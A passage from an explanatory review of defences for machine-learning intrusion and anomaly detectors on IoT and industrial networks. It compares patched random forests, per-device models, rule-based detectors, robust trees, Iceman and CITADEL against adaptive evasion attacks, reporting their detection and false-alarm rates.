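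The researchers measured the same accuracy after essential patching as before. They say the false positive rate was also unchanged, but the published rates conflict by a factor of 100. They do not report either figure for the forest with the additional limit, which detected 92% of attacks. They also warn that limiting every measurement at every leaf would make the model complex and slow, so an operator may prefer to limit only the measurements that attackers are likely to raise.

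### Attacks designed for the defence

Another weakness of the 92% figure is that the attacks in that test were designed for the unpatched forest. An attacker who knew about the new limits would look for traffic that stays within them.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-examined ten methods for detecting images altered to fool a classifier, and found that all ten failed against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. One method, by Grosse and colleagues, added an extra class to the classifier for altered images, much as patching adds a "malicious" leaf. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the attacks when the attacker did not know about it. When Carlini and Wagner designed the attack to evade the detector too, it succeeded every time, and the changes to the images were only about 10% larger.

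A defence that withstands an adaptive attack may still be unsafe. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious way to include the detector in the attack often made a defence look much stronger than it was. Detection rates can also mislead when they are reported without false-alarm rates. On small colour photographs, the extra-class method detected 70% of attacks only by also flagging 40% of unaltered images. A later review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), lists Carlini and Wagner's recommendations, which include reporting both rates and testing on more than one simple dataset.

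Pashamokhtari and colleagues reran their search on the patched forest, which makes this an adaptive test. They found fewer passing sets of conditions than before, and none for attacks above 600 packets a minute. But they report only the number of sets, not how often attacks based on them would succeed, and they did not repeat the live experiment.

Additional patching gives a guarantee against floods above a device's recorded maximum, which is better evidence than any search for attacks that get through. Grosse and colleagues' classifier had to learn from examples what an altered image looks like, so an attacker could find one that it did not recognise. A fixed limit on packets has no such gap for floods that exceed it. Below the limit there is no guarantee, and the result depends on how good the search was.

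### A separate model for each device

Patching does not remove a more basic cause of high scores, which is that a classifier compares the known devices with one another. Sivanathan avoided this by training a separate model for each device, using only that device's normal traffic. On one camera, as described earlier, such a model caught far more of the attacks than a random forest did.

The model describes each minute by 64 numbers: the packet size and rate of eight kinds of traffic, each averaged over the past one, two, four and eight minutes. It condenses these numbers and sorts the normal minutes into 128 to 512 clusters. It then draws a boundary around each cluster that encloses the 97.5% of points nearest the centre. A new minute raises an alarm if it lies outside the boundary of the nearest cluster. Because each boundary is closed on all sides, a measurement that keeps growing will normally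 push the minute outside it.

Sivanathan tested the models on ten devices with 200 attack sessions of about ten minutes each. After he tightened the rule to reject minutes that barely fitted a cluster, the models detected 94.7% of attack minutes. They also flagged 8% of normal minutes, which would mean about 1,150 false alarms a day for ten devices checked once a minute. AdIoTack's forest would produce a similar number at the more believable of its two published false-alarm rates.

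To deal with isolated errors, he tracked a running score for each device. The score falls when the device's model rejects a minute and slowly recovers when the model accepts one. This steadies the output but can hide short attacks. With his settings, ten rejected minutes in a row would lower the score only from 0.99 to 0.98.

The system also missed some attacks that bounced traffic off a device towards a local target, because it did not record what a device sent to others on the local network. In the first round of tests, attacks on a motion sensor from inside the home often went undetected because the sensor normally exchanges local messages with its phone app. Separate models cannot solve either problem without better measurements.

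Separate models are easier to maintain because the operator can retrain one when its device changes without touching the others. The total work grows in proportion to the number of devices. But Sivanathan did not test the models against an adaptive attack. He acknowledged that an attacker might imitate a device's traffic patterns, and suggested adding measurements of packet contents, such as how random they look.

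### Explicit rules and lists of permitted behaviour

A detector can also state the limits of normal behaviour as rules that a person can read. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *IDSForge*, trained a neural network on normal connections to each server and had it produce ranges instead of a score. A rule might require the average packet length and the number of packets each to lie between two values. If H₁ to H_m are the regions that a server's *m* rules describe, the detector works as follows:

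$$\text{accept } x \text{ if } x \in H_1 \cup H_2 \cup \dots \cup H_m; \text{ otherwise raise an alarm.}$$

A connection unlike any normal one matches no rule, so it raises an alarm regardless of how it compares with other known classes. The analyst can see which conditions it failed to meet.

On one set of recorded office traffic, the rules detected 99.64% of malicious connections and flagged 0.34% of normal ones. Even at these rates, if one connection in 10,000 were malicious, only about 3% of the alarms would be real. The detector needed 15,850 rules for this traffic. Suricata, a widely used intrusion detection program, ran them at 7.8 gigabits per second.

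Each of these rules limits only the features the network selects for it, so any other feature can take any value without breaking the rule. The system also learns new rules when more than 1% of the traffic that analysts have checked turns out to be false alarms. It learns them from those false alarms and never stops accepting anything it accepted before. If an analyst mistook an attack for normal traffic, the system would keep accepting it until somebody edited the rules.

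Fu and colleagues calculate how far a flagged connection would have to change to match the nearest rule, and prove that any smaller change leaves it flagged. This calculation helps an operator judge the risk but does not stop an attacker who can make a change that large. They leave for future work any tests against attackers who probe or imitate the rules.

Manufacturers can also supply rules through Manufacturer Usage Description (MUD), an internet standard from 2019. The maker of a device publishes a list of the network connections the device needs, and the customer's router can block everything else. Unlike AdIoTack's packet counts, the list covers which servers a device contacts, so the router could stop a camera from sending its video to a stranger's server.

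These lists work best for devices with a narrow purpose, and only if manufacturers write them accurately and keep them up to date. They also specify little about traffic volume. A flood over a permitted connection would comply with a list that named only servers and protocols. In 2019, Hamza and colleagues added volume monitoring to MUD profiles to detect floods. Pashamokhtari and colleagues mention MUD as a way to detect anomalies but did not test whether it would have stopped their attacks.

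### Robust trees and checks at prediction time

Other researchers have tried to make the trees harder to evade through robust training, which chooses the tests in each tree so that an attacker who can change each feature by a set amount is less likely to change the label. This suits a detector trained on labelled attacks, which should still classify traffic as an attack after the attacker alters it.

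Robust training suits AdIoTack's forest much less well. The forest labels only devices, and the attacker wants the label to stay the same, so training it to keep the label "camera" when camera traffic changes could make evasion easier. Pashamokhtari and colleagues also object that robust training reduces accuracy on normal inputs and does not limit unbounded features.

A defence can check each input for signs of tampering at prediction time, without changing the trees. *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani, describes Iceman, a 2024 prototype that does this for tree ensembles trained on labelled attacks. Before deployment, a verification program searches around each known example and records every region in which a small change would produce the wrong label. At run time, Iceman measures how close an input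 is to these regions, giving more weight to important features, and corrects the label of suspicious inputs.

The tests compared Iceman with GROOT, a method for training robust decision trees, on four traffic datasets, two of them from cars' internal networks. Each test used equal numbers of altered and ordinary inputs.

| Traffic | GROOT: accuracy | GROOT: normal inputs flagged | Iceman: accuracy | Iceman: normal inputs flagged |
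|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding attacks | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Connected devices | 85% | 11% | 98% | 4% |
| Hyundai car | 88% | 0% | 99% | 2% |
| Ford car | 74% | 89% | 100% | 0% |

Robust training can go badly wrong, as GROOT did on the Ford data. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani believe that GROOT enlarged the regions it classified as attacks until they covered most of the normal traffic. They also report that adversarial training made tree ensembles easier to attack.

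Iceman's checks are fast, but finding the regions before deployment took between 33 and 155 minutes. The attacks in these tests changed each feature by at most 0.01% to 0.5% of its range, depending on the dataset, so the results are little evidence of how Iceman would handle a flood that multiplies a measurement a thousandfold. Iceman also needs examples of attacks, which an operator who has recorded only normal behaviour does not have. The test was not adaptive, because the researchers designed the altered inputs to fool the undefended detectors.

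A detector can also add randomness at prediction time, for instance by occasionally flipping the label. According to *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026), this increases the number of queries an attacker needs. The benefit is smaller in a home where the intruder never sees the detector's output, and every flipped label on normal traffic is a potential false alarm.

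### Other tests beside the score

An operator can keep the classifier and add tests for other signs of trouble. *CITADEL* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built to detect radio jamming in factories. It analyses how a Wi-Fi signal changes on its way to the receiver, rather than device traffic, and its classifier was trained to recognise normal conditions and three kinds of jamming.

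In CITADEL, a tiny classifier on each sensor passes suspicious stretches of the signal, called windows, to a more powerful computer. There, a larger classifier labels each window while three tests check whether the window resembles the training data.

The energy test uses the raw numbers *z* that softmax turns into shares:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

This version omits CITADEL's scaling factor. It keeps information that softmax discards. In the earlier softmax example, the ordinary minute and the very strange one had identical scores, but their energies are about −10 and 20, so a limit on energy could easily separate them.

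The distance test measures how far the classifier's internal representation of the window lies from the nearest known class. The reconstruction test compresses and rebuilds the window, then compares the classifier's outputs for the original and the copy. The copy of an unfamiliar window tends to look more like a familiar one, which changes the output.

CITADEL averages the three results and compares the average with a limit that depends on the predicted class. The researchers set these limits using only familiar data, then tested the system on 15 kinds of jamming that were new to it.

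| Tests used | Unfamiliar jamming detected |
|---|---|
| Energy | 8.4% |
| Distance | 57.2% |
| Energy and distance | 57.8% |
| Reconstruction | 94.1% |
| All three | 97.1% |

Energy avoids the flaw in softmax, but it did poorly because the classifier gave some new kinds of jamming raw numbers as high as those for familiar signals. Removing the flaw is therefore not enough if the network's raw numbers don't separate new signals from familiar ones. A threshold on the largest softmax share detected 38.8% of the unfamiliar jamming and flagged 20% of normal windows, compared with 0.4% of normal windows for the complete system.

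The extra tests need a computer with a graphics processor, and the limits need recalibrating at each site. Flagging even 0.4% of windows can create a heavy load. CITADEL examines about four windows a second, so each sensor would flag nearly 1,400 a day, although neighbouring windows overlap and many would belong to the same event.

Bouferroum and colleagues tested their system against adaptive attacks more thoroughly than the other defences here were tested. A white-box attacker who followed the gradients of both the classifier and the reconstruction test got at most about 0.6% of windows through. The researchers attribute this to a conflict between the components, in which a change that fools one does little to fool the others.

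Other attacks did better. One that only queried the system got up to 11.7% of windows through for one kind of jamming, compared with about 5% without any attack. Because this attack used less knowledge of the system than the white-box attack and still beat it, the white-box attack was probably not the strongest possible, which is the danger Carlini and Wagner described. Magmaw, a published program for attacking such signals, got an average of 4.2% of windows through with moderate changes. With the largest changes tested, it got 57.9% of the windows for one kind of jamming past the whole system.

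In most of those cases, Magmaw had evaded the tiny classifier on the sensor, so the window never reached the three tests. Bouferroum and colleagues do not count this as a breach. They argue that such an attack either is too weak to disrupt the connection or will be caught as soon as it does. They altered recorded signals on a computer, so they have not shown this with real transmissions. An operator also gets no alarm about a window that the sensor fails to pass on.
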